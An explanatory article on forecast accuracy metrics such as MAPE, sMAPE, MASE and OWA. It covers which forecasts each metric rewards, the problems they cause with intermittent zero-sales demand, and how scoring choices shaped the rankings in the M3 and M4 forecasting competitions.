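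Weighting errors above and below the forecast differently moves the balance point to whichever quantile the user chooses. If a shop wants enough stock to meet demand on nine days out of ten, it can count each unit of shortage as 0.9 and each unit of surplus as 0.1. The expected loss is then lowest when only a tenth of the probability lies above the forecast. Forecasters call this the pinball loss, and with these weights it rewards the 90% quantile.

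### The fair die

Kolassa and Martin (2011), in *Percentage Errors Can Ruin Your Day (and Rolling the Dice Shows How)*, used the die to demonstrate these effects to business forecasters. Here are the expected scores for each whole number and for the mean:

| Forecast | MAE | MAPE | sMAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.50 | 0.592 | 0.938 |
| 2 | 1.83 | **0.517** | 0.598 |
| 3 | **1.50** | 0.608 | 0.475 |
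| 3.5 | **1.50** | 0.710 | 0.471 |
| 4 | **1.50** | 0.811 | **0.462** |
| 5 | 1.83 | 1.097 | 0.516 |
| 6 | 2.50 | 1.450 | 0.613 |

A forecast of 3 misses the rolls 1 to 6 by 2, 1, 0, 1, 2 and 3, so its MAE is 1.5. A forecast of 4 misses by 3, 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2, which gives the same MAE. Any forecast between 3 and 4 also scores 1.5, because three outcomes lie on each side.

For MAPE, the sum at a forecast of 2 is

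$$\frac{1}{6}\left(\frac{1}{1}+\frac{0}{2}+\frac{1}{3}+\frac{2}{4}+\frac{3}{5}+\frac{4}{6}\right)=\frac{3.1}{6}=0.517$$

Taking the weighted median gives the same answer without trying every forecast. The weights 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and 1/6 add up to 2.45, and half of that is 1.225. The outcome 1 has a weight of 1, which is below half, and adding the outcome 2 brings the total to 1.5, which is above half, so the weighted median is 2.

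For sMAPE, the sums at 4 and 3 are

$$\frac{1}{6}\left(\frac{6}{5}+\frac{4}{6}+\frac{2}{7}+0+\frac{2}{9}+\frac{4}{10}\right)=0.462$$

$$\frac{1}{6}\left(\frac{4}{4}+\frac{2}{5}+0+\frac{2}{7}+\frac{4}{8}+\frac{6}{9}\right)=0.475$$

MAPE penalizes a forecast of 3.5, the average roll, so heavily that even a forecast of 1, the lowest possible roll, scores better. A blog post by SAS, a statistics software company, describes what would happen if the rolls were customer demand. Forecasters whose only goal was a low MAPE, and who knew how to minimize it, would deliberately forecast too low, and their company might run short of stock and serve its customers badly.

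sMAPE's preference for 4 is much weaker. Its scores for 3, 3.5 and 4 are so close that an evaluator would need about 1,700 rolls before the average gap between 3 and 4 reached twice its standard error. On a die, then, sMAPE does little harm.

Kolassa and Martin also examined other ways to repair the percentage error, but none of them makes the mean of 3.5 the best forecast for a die roll. Dividing by the forecast instead of the actual raises the best forecast to 5. Dividing by the larger of the two gives 4, as sMAPE does. Dividing by the actual but capping each percentage error at 100% gives 3.

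### What sMAPE rewards

The same small step shows why sMAPE has no simple counterpart to the weighted median. When the forecast F rises by d, the term for an outcome A changes by about 4A·d/(A + F)², rising if A is below F and falling if A is above it. The factor 4A/(A + F)² acts as a weight, but it depends on F, so the weights change as the forecast moves towards the balance point. For a given forecast, the outcomes closest to it in ratio have the most weight, and outcomes many times larger or smaller have little.

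Kolassa notes in his 2026 paper that when the actuals are counts, the forecast with the lowest average sMAPE is always a whole number. This follows from the formula in the previous section, 2 tanh(|ln(F/A)|/2). On a logarithmic scale, each term is zero when the forecast equals its outcome and rises on both sides, steeply at first and then more slowly. Between two neighbouring outcomes, every term therefore curves like the top of an arch. So does their average, which must then be lowest at one of the two ends. This means the best forecast under sMAPE is one of the possible outcomes, so it can never be 1.4 for a product that sells 1.4 units a day on average.

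sMAPE behaves better for quantities that vary smoothly. Suppose the logarithm of next month's sales has a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5, and that median sales are 100, which makes the mean 113. The forecast with the lowest expected error is 78 under MAPE and 100 under both MAE and sMAPE, because the distribution and sMAPE are both symmetric on the logarithmic scale. For large, strictly positive quantities of this kind, the best forecast for sMAPE is therefore also the best for MAE.

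The agreement breaks down for small counts. Suppose daily sales follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for independent purchases at a steady average rate, and a chain has 100 shops with the same rate:

| Mean per shop | Days without a sale | MAE rewards | sMAPE rewards | Total sales, 100 shops | Total forecast, MAE | Total forecast, sMAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 55% | 0 | 0 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
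| 0.75 | 47% | 1 | 0 | 75 | 100 | 0 |
| 1.40 | 25% | 1 | 2 | 140 | 100 | 200 |
| 3.00 | 5% | 3 | 3 | 300 | 300 | 300 |

When mean sales are 1.4, the chain would order 43% too much if it added up the forecasts that sMAPE rewards, and 29% too little if it added up those that MAE rewards. When mean sales are 0.75, it would order nothing if it used the sMAPE forecasts. Under either metric, the forecasts can be too high or too low depending on the mean, so a manager can't correct the total by adding a fixed percentage.

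### Days with no sales

On a day without sales, any positive forecast gets the maximum sMAPE error of 200%, so a forecast of 0.01 units scores as badly as a forecast of 1,000. Hewamalage and colleagues conclude that using sMAPE on an intermittent series, one with many zeros, in effect requires a method to predict exact zeros. Many methods never do, because they forecast an average, which is positive if the product has sold at all.

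How many zeros does it take before a forecaster should always say zero? Let z be the probability of a zero, and let s be the best sMAPE, as a fraction, that any single forecast can reach on the non-zero outcomes. A forecast of zero is perfect when the actual is zero and scores 2 otherwise, so its expected score is 2(1 - z). The best positive forecast scores 2 when the actual is zero and s otherwise, which comes to 2z + (1 - z)s. Zero wins if

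$$2(1-z) < 2z + (1-z)s$$

Collecting the terms with z gives

$$z > \frac{2-s}{4-s}$$

If the non-zero sales were always the same number, s would be 0 and the threshold would be 50%. The threshold falls as the non-zero sales get harder to predict. It is 43.5% if they follow the die (s = 0.462) and 33.3% if s is 1. MAE rewards forecasting zero once half of the outcomes are zero, because the median is then zero. The sMAPE threshold is never above 50%, so sMAPE starts to reward forecasting zero at the same share of zeros as MAE or a lower one.

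A hypothetical product sells nothing with probability 0.45 each day and otherwise sells as many units as a die shows. Its mean sales are 0.55 × 3.5 = 1.925 units a day.

| Forecast | MAE | sMAPE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.925 | **1.10** |
| 1 | **1.825** | 1.416 |
| 1.925 (the mean) | 1.902 | 1.241 |
| 4 | 2.625 | 1.154 |

MAE rewards a forecast of 1, because sales are 0 or 1 on 54% of days. sMAPE rewards 0, and its best positive forecast is 4, more than twice the mean. A shop that wants to meet demand on nine days out of ten needs 5 units, since sales are 5 or fewer on 91% of days.

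MAPE is undefined for this product until the evaluator decides how to treat days without sales, and that decision determines which forecast scores best. *How We Deal with Zero Actuals Has a Huge Impact* (Kolassa, 2023) describes this problem. If the evaluator leaves those days out, only the die rolls count and a forecast of 2 gets the best MAPE, however rarely the product sells. If the evaluator instead counts any positive forecast on such a day as an infinite error and 0/0 as 1, as de Myttenaere and colleagues do, zero is the only forecast with a finite score.

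### Slow sellers in real and simulated data

Real data often lie well past these thresholds. *Forecasting intermittent time series with Gaussian Processes and Tweedie likelihood* (2025) uses about 40,000 intermittent series from five collections. In two of them, RAF and OnlineRetail, the median series is zero 90% of the time, so both MAE and sMAPE reward a forecast of zero for a typical product. In the Auto collection the median share of zeros is 35%, so MAE would reward a positive forecast for the typical series. sMAPE would too, unless the non-zero demand were so erratic that even the best forecast of it had an sMAPE above 92%.

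Forecasting methods show the same pattern. *When Does Pooling Pay?* (2025) compared methods by MASE, which divides the MAE by a number the forecast can't influence. Like the MAE, MASE therefore rewards forecasting the median. Forecasting zero for every product on every day had the best MASE on Online Retail, at 1.84 against 2.08 for TSB, a method designed for intermittent demand. It also had the best MASE on the RAF and Carparts collections. On Auto, which has fewer zeros, a method other than the zero forecast had the best MASE.

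A forecast of zero is useless for stocking a shop, so MASE is unsuitable for choosing a stocking method for these data. More worryingly, a method that looks sophisticated can win for the same reason. *Foundation or Formula?* (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026) tested TimesFM-3, a Google forecasting model that was trained on a huge collection of series and can forecast new ones without further training. On one of the paper's nine simulated processes, where 30% of periods have a sale and the average sale is 5 units, TimesFM-3's MASE was 22% to 27% lower than that of the best general-purpose statistical method.

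When the researchers added the all-zero forecast, the advantage turned out to be hollow:

| Forecast | MASE | RMSSE | Bias (scaled) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero every time | 0.668–0.718 | 0.785–0.825 | -0.72 to -0.67 |
| TimesFM-3, median | 0.683–0.780 | 0.774–0.806 | -0.67 to -0.57 |
| TimesFM-3, mean of its deciles | 0.915–1.002 | 0.694–0.760 | -0.06 to -0.01 |
| Mean of the past | 0.924–0.975 | 0.692–0.744 | -0.07 to -0.02 |

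The ranges cover four lengths of history. RMSSE is the counterpart of MASE for squared errors and rewards forecasts of the mean. TimesFM-3 forecasts the median of its predicted distribution, which is close to zero for this process. It beat the other methods on MASE because it forecast almost no sales, and a company that ordered stock based on its forecasts would constantly run out. The four other models of this type tested behaved similarly.

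The model's predicted distribution contained the information for a better forecast. When the researchers averaged its nine deciles (the points that divide the distribution into tenths), the bias almost vanished, but MASE got worse. Because the model and its predicted distribution stayed the same, this is the study's clearest evidence that the metric and the chosen summary caused the problem. Ebrahim and colleagues are right to dismiss sMAPE as uninformative for this process. With 70% zeros, the expected sMAPE is 60% for a forecast of zero and more than 140% for any positive forecast.

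Simulated demand that is independent from one period to the next is an easy case for simple methods, as the researchers acknowledge. But *Accuracy Is Not Service* (2026) found the same conflict between accuracy and stock in a study of 4,558 materials. It compared the standard version of Chronos, another pre-trained forecasting model, with a version that centres its inputs on the non-zero demands. The standard version had the better MASE (0.834 against 0.955) but forecast too low, by 2.27 on average, while the modified version was almost unbiased (+0.14). For a service target of 90%, the stock would have covered approximately 77.8% of demand with the standard version and 92.4% with the modified one.

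A higher MASE does not always mean better service, though. Another variant in the same study combined the probability of a sale with a deliberately high estimate of its size. Its MASE was 2.20, and it needed about twice as much stock as the modified Chronos but covered only 88.1% of demand. So MASE correctly ranked this forecast as the worst of the three but put the other two in the wrong order.

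Better accuracy may also fail to improve stock decisions for other reasons. In a 2025 Foresight study of three Belgian food companies, Joost van der Haar, Yves Sagaert and Robert Boute found that better forecasts don't necessarily lead to better inventory decisions, and that predicting the order quantity directly could save a lot of money on the smoother series.

### Repairs

Kolassa judges sMAPE unnecessary or dangerous, partly because of how it treats small counts and zeros. For large positive quantities it is mostly harmless but unnecessary, because MAE or the log ratio can do the same job and it is clearer which forecast they reward. For slow-selling products sMAPE is dangerous, yet people often choose it for them because it can still be calculated in cases where MAPE can't.

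Some researchers have tried to mend the formula instead. *Recurrent Neural Networks for Time Series Forecasting* (2019) uses a version by Suilin that puts a floor under the denominator. The sum of actual and forecast becomes

$$\max(|A|+|F|+0.1,\; 0.6)$$

The floor prevents division by numbers close to zero, as intended. For an actual of zero, a forecast of 0.01 now scores 3.3% instead of 200%, but a forecast of 1 still scores 182% and a forecast of 4 scores 195%. For the product with 45% zeros, a forecast of zero still has the lowest expected score, at 1.058, compared with 1.064 for a forecast of 0.01 and 1.128 for the best whole number above zero. The floor is therefore fairer to methods that forecast nearly zero, but it still rewards forecasting zero. It also makes the score depend on the units of the data again, because 0.6 means 0.6 kettles if sales are recorded in single kettles and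 600 if they are recorded in thousands.

The modified formula in Smyl's *Sparse-Proof sMAPE* (2025) is another repair. Kolassa's reply, *Know Your Errors!* (2025), gives the good advice to simulate a metric before adopting it, which takes little effort. The evaluator invents a plausible distribution of outcomes, tries a range of constant forecasts, and finds which one gets the lowest average score. If nobody would want to use that forecast, the metric is wrong for that kind of data. Simulating a die and a coin is enough to show this problem with sMAPE.

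The threshold for zero is also a quick way to check many proposed repairs. If a metric has a ceiling c, and both a positive forecast for a zero actual and a zero forecast for a positive actual reach it, then forecasting zero gives the lowest average error once the share of zero actuals passes (c - s)/(2c - s). Here s is the lowest average error that a positive forecast can achieve on the positive actuals. Dividing by the larger of the two numbers, an alternative that Kolassa and Martin examined, has a ceiling of 1 and an s of 0.339 on the die. Its threshold is about 40%, even lower than sMAPE's.

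In an earlier talk, *Assessing predictive count data distributions*, Kolassa (2016) recommended reporting the bias next to any MAE, MAPE or MASE, and using squared errors, scaled if necessary, to compare single-number forecasts. This would have exposed the near-zero forecasts of TimesFM-3 at once. He thought it better still to forecast the whole distribution. He compared two products that each sell 0.4 units a day on average and have a median of zero. Sales of the first follow a Poisson distribution, and sales of the second are more erratic. The chance of selling more than three units in a day is 0.08% for the first and 2.6% for the second. Because the two products have the same mean and median, a forecast of either number would not show a shop that the second needs more safety stock.

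### Whether people forecast for the metric

The forecast a metric rewards matters only if something moves forecasts towards it. This can happen without anyone trying to game the metric. A program trained to minimise MAPE will learn the weighted median, even if its users have never heard of it. Running several programs and keeping the one with the lowest sMAPE has a similar effect, because the comparison favours forecasts close to the number sMAPE rewards.

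In a 2025 opinion piece in Foresight, Patrick Bower, a supply-chain manager who has worked for Kraft Foods and Cadbury, calls it "a profoundly silly statement" that the choice of metric encourages people to forecast too high or too low. His evidence is a consulting project from about 20 years ago, in which his team analysed demand across several businesses and found that all of them forecast too high, whatever accuracy measure they used. According to Bower, sales and marketing staff believed in their own plans, and planners added up the gains these staff expected without checking for overlap.

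Bower did find some people who manipulated forecasts. Some kept a forecast high to postpone bad news or protect a budget, and a few forecast low to exceed the target later. He says none of this was related to the metric. He also suspects that few people in sales and marketing know how their company calculates accuracy, and notes that a deliberately low forecast would hurt the company's service figures.

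Gneiting cites surveys from 1995, 2006 and 2007 in which 44% to 52% of business respondents used the absolute percentage error, so some of Bower's clients probably did too. If so, they forecast too high even though their metric rewarded forecasting too low, and something outweighed that incentive. Paul Goodwin, writing in the same issue, reports on about 147,000 company forecasts in which managers' changes reduced accuracy, especially when they raised the forecast. That also points to optimism as the main cause.

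Bower's conclusion still goes further than his evidence. He describes one project from memory and gives no figures. The metric could have had an effect even though forecasts were too high under every metric, because firms using MAPE may have over-forecast by less than the others. His best argument about ignorance concerns sales staff, but a demand planner whose bonus depends on the formula has the most reason to study it. The SAS post's claim applies only to someone like that, who is judged on MAPE alone and can do the math, and Bower may be right that few such people exist.

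Laboratory evidence supports his view that people don't naturally work out the best answer for a metric. In *What point of a distribution summarises point predictions?* (2019), Kröger and Pierrot showed participants known distributions and asked for their best guess of the next draw. Only 5% of the forecasts corresponded to a percentile, such as the median, while almost 60% corresponded to a value such as the mean or the mode. So a person asked for a forecast will probably not give the median, which MAE rewards, let alone the weighted median that MAPE rewards. But the request was vague, so the result may not apply to people whose pay has depended on one formula for years.

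A company that changes its metric could test the incentive directly by comparing the bias of its planners' forecasts for the same products before and after the change. If Bower is right, the bias would stay the same. Forecasts from a program retrained on the new metric would shift whether or not Bower is right.

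## The M3 and M4 forecasting competitions

A single formula determines who wins a forecasting competition, so entrants have an incentive to tailor their forecasts to it that most company planners lack. Spyros Makridakis has organised the best-known contests, the M-competitions, since the early 1980s. The first relied mainly on MAPE, M3 switched to sMAPE in 2000, and M4 combined sMAPE with MASE in 2018. Each change addressed a complaint about the earlier formula but created new problems.

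### Why M3 used sMAPE

Forecasters in the 1990s did not agree on a metric. Most textbooks recommended MAPE, while Armstrong, Collopy and Robert Fildes preferred medians and geometric means of various errors. In the working paper *Evaluating Accuracy (or Error) Measures*, Makridakis and Michèle Hibon judged the candidates by two statistical criteria and two criteria that matter to users, and found that none was best on all four. For reporting the accuracy of a single method, they preferred sMAPE and mean squared error. For comparing a method with a benchmark, they preferred the MAPE of Naive 2 (the naive forecast applied to seasonally adjusted data) minus the MAPE of the method.

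Mean squared error depends on the units of the data, so of the two metrics they preferred for reporting, only sMAPE could sensibly be averaged over thousands of unrelated series. M3 had 3,003 of them. The International Institute of Forecasters lists 828 series on individual firms, 731 on national economies, 519 on industries, 413 on populations, 308 on finance and 204 others. Each method had to forecast 6 periods ahead for yearly series, 18 for monthly series and 8 for the rest:

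| | Yearly | Quarterly | Monthly | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series | 645 | 756 | 1,428 | 174 | 3,003 |
| Forecasts per method | 3,870 | 6,048 | 25,704 | 1,392 | 37,014 |
| Share of series | 21% | 25% | 48% | 6% | |
| Share of forecasts | 10% | 16% | 69% | 4% | |

According to the University of Nicosia's *M3 competition* page, the organisers wanted to repeat the earlier competitions with more series and more participants, especially researchers working on neural networks. They compared 24 methods and reported four measures besides the mean sMAPE:

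- the median of the symmetric percentage errors
- each method's average rank
- the percentage of cases in which it beat a benchmark
- the median of its errors relative to a benchmark's

Ranks and percentages of wins avoid the problem of averaging errors in different units, but they ignore the size of the errors. In *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, Hyndman and Koehler left both out for this reason, and because a method's rank depends on how many other methods are compared.

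### Whether the winner depended on the metric

The best method by sMAPE was Theta, which forecasts a series' long-run trend and its short-run movements separately and averages the two. Chen and colleagues later rescored 22 of the M3 methods, together with the naive forecast, on nine metrics. They used only the first six periods of each forecast, because all the series had at least that many. This table shows some of the ranks among the 23 methods:

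| Method | MAE | RMSE | MAPE | sMAPE | MASE | MASE, extremes removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theta | 2 | 11 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ForecastX | 1 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| ForecastPro | 6 | 15 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| Robust-Trend | 19 | 14 | 21 | 19 | 4 | 8 |
| Rule-based forecasting | 8 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 19 | 21 |
| AutoBox2 | 3 | 3 | 11 | 10 | 23 | 6 |
| Single exponential smoothing | 7 | 1 | 12 | 12 | 18 | 19 |
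| Naive forecast | 20 | 9 | 23 | 23 | 22 | 23 |

Theta and ForecastX, a commercial program, took the first two places on MAE, MAPE, sMAPE and MASE, but further down the table the ranking depended heavily on the metric. Robust-Trend was 4th on MASE and 19th on sMAPE, while rule-based forecasting was 6th on sMAPE and 19th on MASE. The rank correlation between sMAPE and MASE was only 0.59, where 1 means the rankings agree completely and 0 means they are unrelated.

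A few extreme errors caused part of the disagreement between the metrics. When Chen and colleagues removed them with a 3% trimming rule, AutoBox2 rose from last place to 6th on MASE, and the correlation between sMAPE and MASE rose to 0.75. RMSE changed most, as its correlation with MASE rose from -0.11 to 0.71. The untrimmed RMSE ranking therefore mainly showed which methods had avoided a few very large errors on series with large numbers. MAE and sMAPE agreed more than one might expect for metrics with such different weights, with a correlation of 0.82 before trimming and 0.97 after.

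### Scores that Hyndman could not reproduce

Some forecasts submitted to M3 were negative, and the competition's version of sMAPE could give these a negative score. Lower scores are better, so an absurd forecast could improve a method's average. A forecast of -150 for an actual value of 100 would score -1,000% instead of the modern formula's 200%. Each such forecast would lower a method's average by only about 0.03 percentage points compared with the modern formula, if all 37,014 forecasts count equally. Theta's published average was 13.01% and ForecastPro's was 13.19%, so six such forecasts could have reversed their order.

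Hyndman reported on Hyndsight that he could not reproduce the published scores. With the modern formula, he mostly got slightly lower scores, such as 12.76% instead of 13.01% for Theta, and 13.72% instead of 14.01% for B-J automatic, an automated version of a standard statistical model.

The averaging rule probably explains most of the gap between Hyndman's results and the published ones. Hyndman scored each series first and then averaged the 3,003 scores. The published sMAPE of B-J automatic was 17.73% on yearly series, 10.26% on quarterly, 14.81% on monthly and 5.06% on the others. Weighting these four figures by the number of series gives 13.73%, almost exactly Hyndman's result. Weighting them by the number of forecasts gives 14.01%, the published result. For Theta, the two weightings give 12.73% and 13.01%. The organisers therefore seem to have averaged over all individual forecasts,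 which gave the monthly series 69% of the weight instead of 48%. Anyone who compares a new method's sMAPE with the published M3 figures should use the same rule, because the choice of rule changes the score by more than the difference between first and second place.

### Three series that broke the other metrics

Hyndman and Koehler's 2006 paper made a broader objection. They recommended none of the measures used in the first M-competition or M3, because all of them can be infinite, undefined or misleading on ordinary data. They showed this with three series:

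- N0472, a series from M3 in which the same value sometimes occurs twice in a row. The naive forecast is then exactly right, and any metric that divides by its error divides by zero.
- The monthly returns of Walt Disney shares, which include negative values and exact zeros. MAPE divides by zero, and M3's version of sMAPE can turn negative.
- Monthly sales of a lubricant sold in large containers, which also include zeros.

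Hyndman and Koehler forecast each series with four simple methods: the historical mean, the naive forecast, and two forms of exponential smoothing, which averages past values with more weight on recent ones. They scored the forecasts both on the data used for fitting and on later data. Only MASE gave a usable number in every case. They argued that these were not freak cases, because zeros, negative values and repeated values are common in real data. This is clearly right for intermittent demand, as the RAF and OnlineRetail collections show. The argument applies less to M3, where all the data were positive, though series N0472 shows that the measure based on errors relative to a benchmark could fail there too.

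MASE's denominator averages the naive errors over the whole history, so one repeated value can't make it zero. MASE also works with only one forecast per series, whereas dividing a method's MAE by the baseline's MAE over the same period requires several, because with just one it becomes a ratio of two single errors. Hyndman and Koehler could therefore rescore M3 separately for each number of periods ahead, averaging the scaled errors over all the series.

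MASE scores are easy to misread. In the rescoring by Chen and colleagues, the naive forecast had a MASE of 2.13, even though MASE measures errors relative to those of the naive forecast. Its errors were about twice as large in the forecast period as in the history, partly because the forecasts looked up to six steps ahead and the denominator, as in the café example, only one. Chen and colleagues mistakenly say that the errors were smaller in the forecast period.

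Hyndman and Koehler proposed scaled errors as the standard measure of accuracy. *A note on the Mean Absolute Scaled Error* (2015) gives a statistical argument for them. The usual test of whether two methods are equally accurate, which Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995, checks whether the average difference between the two methods' losses at each point could be zero. The test requires those differences to have well-behaved means and variances. The note uses simulations to illustrate that MASE meets this requirement and various other criteria don't.

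### M4 and the combined score

By the time M4 was announced, researchers had used the M3 series for so many years that Hyndman, in *M4 Forecasting Competition*, described the series as "done to death". He welcomed the new data but had misgivings about the contest's design, including its lack of a leaderboard that would let entrants see their scores and improve. According to the University of Nicosia's *M4 competition* page, the contest ran from 1 January to 31 May 2018 and used 100,000 real series.

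M4 ranked the forecasts by the overall weighted average (OWA), which gives equal weight to sMAPE and MASE after dividing each by the score of Naive 2:

$$\text{OWA} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\overline{\text{sMAPE}}}{\overline{\text{sMAPE}}_{\text{Naive 2}}}+\frac{\overline{\text{MASE}}}{\overline{\text{MASE}}_{\text{Naive 2}}}\right)$$

The bars denote averages of the scores of individual series. Naive 2 has an OWA of 1 by definition, and lower is better. Dividing by Naive 2's scores is necessary because sMAPE is a percentage and MASE is a ratio, so an average of the raw numbers would depend on whether sMAPE is written as 11.4 or 0.114. The organisers reported a correlation of about 0.90 between the two metrics, but combined them because they could still rank methods differently.

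An entrant had to submit one forecast that would score well on both metrics. The metrics conflicted less than they would have for slow-selling products, because a forecast near the median scores best on both when quantities are large and positive. The organisers had also added a constant to the few series with values below 10, which kept the denominators of sMAPE away from zero but made the percentages on those series artificially small. For example, an actual of 2 and a forecast of 3 give an sMAPE of 40%, but adding 8 to both numbers reduces it to 9.5%.

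These are the scores of the six best entries and two benchmarks:

| Entry | sMAPE | MASE | OWA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smyl | 11.37% | 1.536 | 0.821 |
| Montero-Manso and colleagues | 11.72% | 1.551 | 0.838 |
| Pawlikowski and colleagues | 11.85% | 1.547 | 0.841 |
| Jaganathan and Prakash | 11.70% | 1.571 | 0.842 |
| Fiorucci and Louzada | 11.84% | 1.554 | 0.843 |
| Petropoulos and Svetunkov | 11.89% | 1.565 | 0.848 |
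| Combination benchmark | 12.56% | 1.663 | 0.898 |
| Naive 2 | 13.56% | 1.912 | 1.000 |

Slawek Smyl, who worked at Uber, won on both sMAPE and MASE with a method that combined exponential smoothing and a neural network. *The M4 Competition*, the organisers' report, calls this method the biggest surprise of the contest because its sMAPE was close to 10% better than that of the combination benchmark, an average of three simple statistical methods. Some other teams ranked differently on the two metrics. Jaganathan and Prakash were second on sMAPE but sixth on MASE, while Pawlikowski's team was fifth on sMAPE and second on MASE. Montero-Manso's team was third on both, which put it second overall, only 0.005 ahead of fifth place on OWA.

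The M4 organisers published the actual values in July 2018. Methods developed since then could have learned from them, so a good M4 score today does not show that a method can forecast values nobody has seen.

### Which series the average reflects

Yearly, quarterly and monthly data made up 95% of M4's 100,000 series, so an average over all of them barely reflects accuracy on hourly, daily or weekly data. Felici and Sudoso (2023), in *Optimizing accuracy and diversity*, tested a way of combining forecasts on only the yearly, quarterly and monthly series because there were too few of the others.

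But the number of series isn't the only thing that determines the weight of a frequency. A frequency with large errors also contributes more to the average. Smyl's results show this:

| Frequency | Series | Mean sMAPE | Share of sMAPE total | Mean MASE | Share of MASE total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 23,000 | 13.18% | 27% | 2.98 | 45% |
| Quarterly | 24,000 | 9.68% | 20% | 1.12 | 17% |
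| Monthly | 48,000 | 12.13% | 51% | 0.88 | 28% |
| Weekly | 359 | 7.82% | 0.2% | 2.36 | 0.6% |
| Daily | 4,227 | 3.17% | 1.2% | 3.45 | 9.5% |
| Hourly | 414 | 9.33% | 0.3% | 0.89 | 0.2% |

Monthly series contribute half of the sMAPE total, roughly in line with their number. Yearly series contribute more to the MASE total than monthly ones, although there are fewer than half as many, because of how MASE is scaled. M4 used the seasonal naive forecast to scale monthly errors, so the denominator is the average change over one year for both monthly and yearly series. Yearly forecasts extend up to six years ahead, while most monthly forecasts extend no more than one year. The average MASE is about three times as high for yearly series as for monthly ones, though yearly series aren't necessarily three times harder to forecast.

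The daily series show how much a small group can differ from the rest. Egrioglu and Fildes (2020), in *A Note on the Robustness of Performance of Methods and Rankings*, recalculated the top ten entries' OWA with medians instead of means. On the daily series, Smyl scored 1.06, worse than Naive 2, and Pawlikowski's team scored 0.71. The daily series made up only about 4% of the total, so they could have little effect on the overall ranking. If each of the six frequencies counted equally, the same median-based figures would average 0.76 for Pawlikowski's team, 0.81 for Montero-Manso's and 0.83 for Smyl. That ranking would be fair for somebody who needs one method for all frequencies, but one weekly series would count as much as 134 monthly ones, so a few unusual weekly series could decide the result.

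Egrioglu and Fildes had a different purpose in using medians. The errors for individual series are heavily skewed. Smyl's median sMAPE was 6.3%, little more than half his mean, because the errors on the hardest series were so large. With medians over all 100,000 series, the winner changes:

| Entry | Median sMAPE | Median MASE | OWA from medians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montero-Manso and colleagues | 6.259% | 0.932 | 0.8037 |
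| Smyl | 6.265% | 0.933 | 0.8048 |
| Pawlikowski and colleagues | 6.361% | 0.927 | 0.8082 |

They conclude that the mean is unsuitable for such skewed errors and that M4's rankings are less robust than its organisers suggested. The first claim goes too far. A median ignores how bad the worst forecasts are, which matters to anyone who has to use every forecast. The second is fair, though the first two entries in the table are so close that it's better to call them tied than to name a new winner.

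They also counted how often each of the top ten had the lowest sMAPE on a series. Smyl, the winner of M4, was ahead again, but with only 18.5% of the series, so another of the ten was more accurate on more than four series out of five. The entry that came tenth on OWA was second by this count, with 14.2% of all series, 28.7% of the weekly ones and 25.6% of the daily ones.

### Dividing averages and averaging ratios

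OWA divides one overall average by another. An evaluator could instead divide by the baseline on each series and average the ratios. Felici and Sudoso use both versions, calling the one for a single series sOWA, and the two can disagree about whether a method beats the baseline at all. Suppose there are two series, and consider only the sMAPE half of the score:

| | Baseline's sMAPE | Method's sMAPE | Ratio |
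|---|---|---|---|
| Series 1 | 2% | 4% | 2.00 |
| Series 2 | 40% | 30% | 0.75 |
| Mean | 21% | 17% | 1.375 |

Dividing the averages gives 17/21 = 0.81, so the method looks 19% better than the baseline. Averaging the ratios gives 1.375, so it looks 37.5% worse. The relationship between the two is easiest to see if $e_i$ is the method's score on series i and $b_i$ is the baseline's:

$$\frac{\sum_i e_i}{\sum_i b_i} = \sum_i \frac{b_i}{\sum_j b_j}\cdot\frac{e_i}{b_i}$$

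The ratio of averages is an average of the individual ratios, weighted by the baseline's error on each series. Series 2 therefore gets 40/42 of the weight, or 95%. In M4, the series on which Naive 2 did badly counted most, even though sMAPE and MASE had already removed the effect of units.

The organisers defended OWA, in a passage that Egrioglu and Fildes quote, as more robust than typical relative measures because it is calculated only once, at the end. This is a good argument, because if the baseline had had an sMAPE of 0.02% on series 1, its ratio would have been 200 and would have dominated the average, while OWA would barely have changed. Averages of ratios are also biased in favour of the baseline. But with OWA, a method can double the error on many easy series and still look good if it does well on the hard ones.

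Felici and Sudoso instead use the ratios to measure how accurate each method is on a single series, which an average over the whole competition can't show. They need this because they train a neural network to choose and weight nine forecasting methods for each series. They report the network's final accuracy with the overall OWA.

### When the history is a poor yardstick

MASE is misleading when a series' past is a poor guide to the size of later errors. Hewamalage and colleagues describe several cases, the most obvious of which is a level shift, a sudden and lasting change in the size of the numbers. Suppose a product's weekly sales have stayed near 100 and changed by 2 on average, and then a new customer raises them to 150. A method that forecast 110 misses by 40, and the naive forecast of 100 misses by 50. The method's error is 0.8 times the baseline's, but its MASE is 40/2 = 20. If the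 evaluator averages this with a MASE of 1 from another series, the shifted series supplies 95% of the total.

A shift inside the history has the opposite effect. If 30 weeks of data contain one jump of 50 and the other 28 changes average 2, the denominator rises from 2 to 3.7. An error of 4 then scores 1.1 instead of 2.0, though forecasting has become no easier. Steady trends distort the score less, because the naive forecast misses by the amount of the trend at every step and the denominator includes those misses.

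A history with hardly any changes is worse. For example, a price might stay at 50 for years and rise once to 51, so that only one of its 59 monthly changes isn't zero. The denominator of MASE is then 1/59, and a forecast that misses by 1 has a MASE of 59. Among 999 other series with a MASE of 1, this series would raise the average from 1.00 to 1.06, which is more than the gap in MASE between first and sixth place in M4. If the price had never changed, the denominator would be zero and MASE would be undefined or infinite. Hewamalage and colleagues call this rare but possible, mainly for short intermittent series.

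Long forecasts inflate MASE even when nothing unusual happens; the naive forecast itself scored 2.13 on M3. One remedy is to calculate the past naive errors over the same distance as the forecasts, so the denominator for a forecast six years ahead would be the average absolute change over six years. Hewamalage and colleagues accept this in principle but warn that it is complicated to implement and harder to explain. It also needs a long history, which many yearly series lack; the shortest in M4 had only 13 observations.

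They suggest calculating the MAE on each series and ranking the methods by it, as a more robust way to compare methods over series of different scales. Ranks need no denominator, so neither a level shift nor a constant history can distort them. But a method that is slightly ahead on every series except one would still come first, even if its error on that series were very large.

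## Managers' changes to sales forecasts: averaging error ratios

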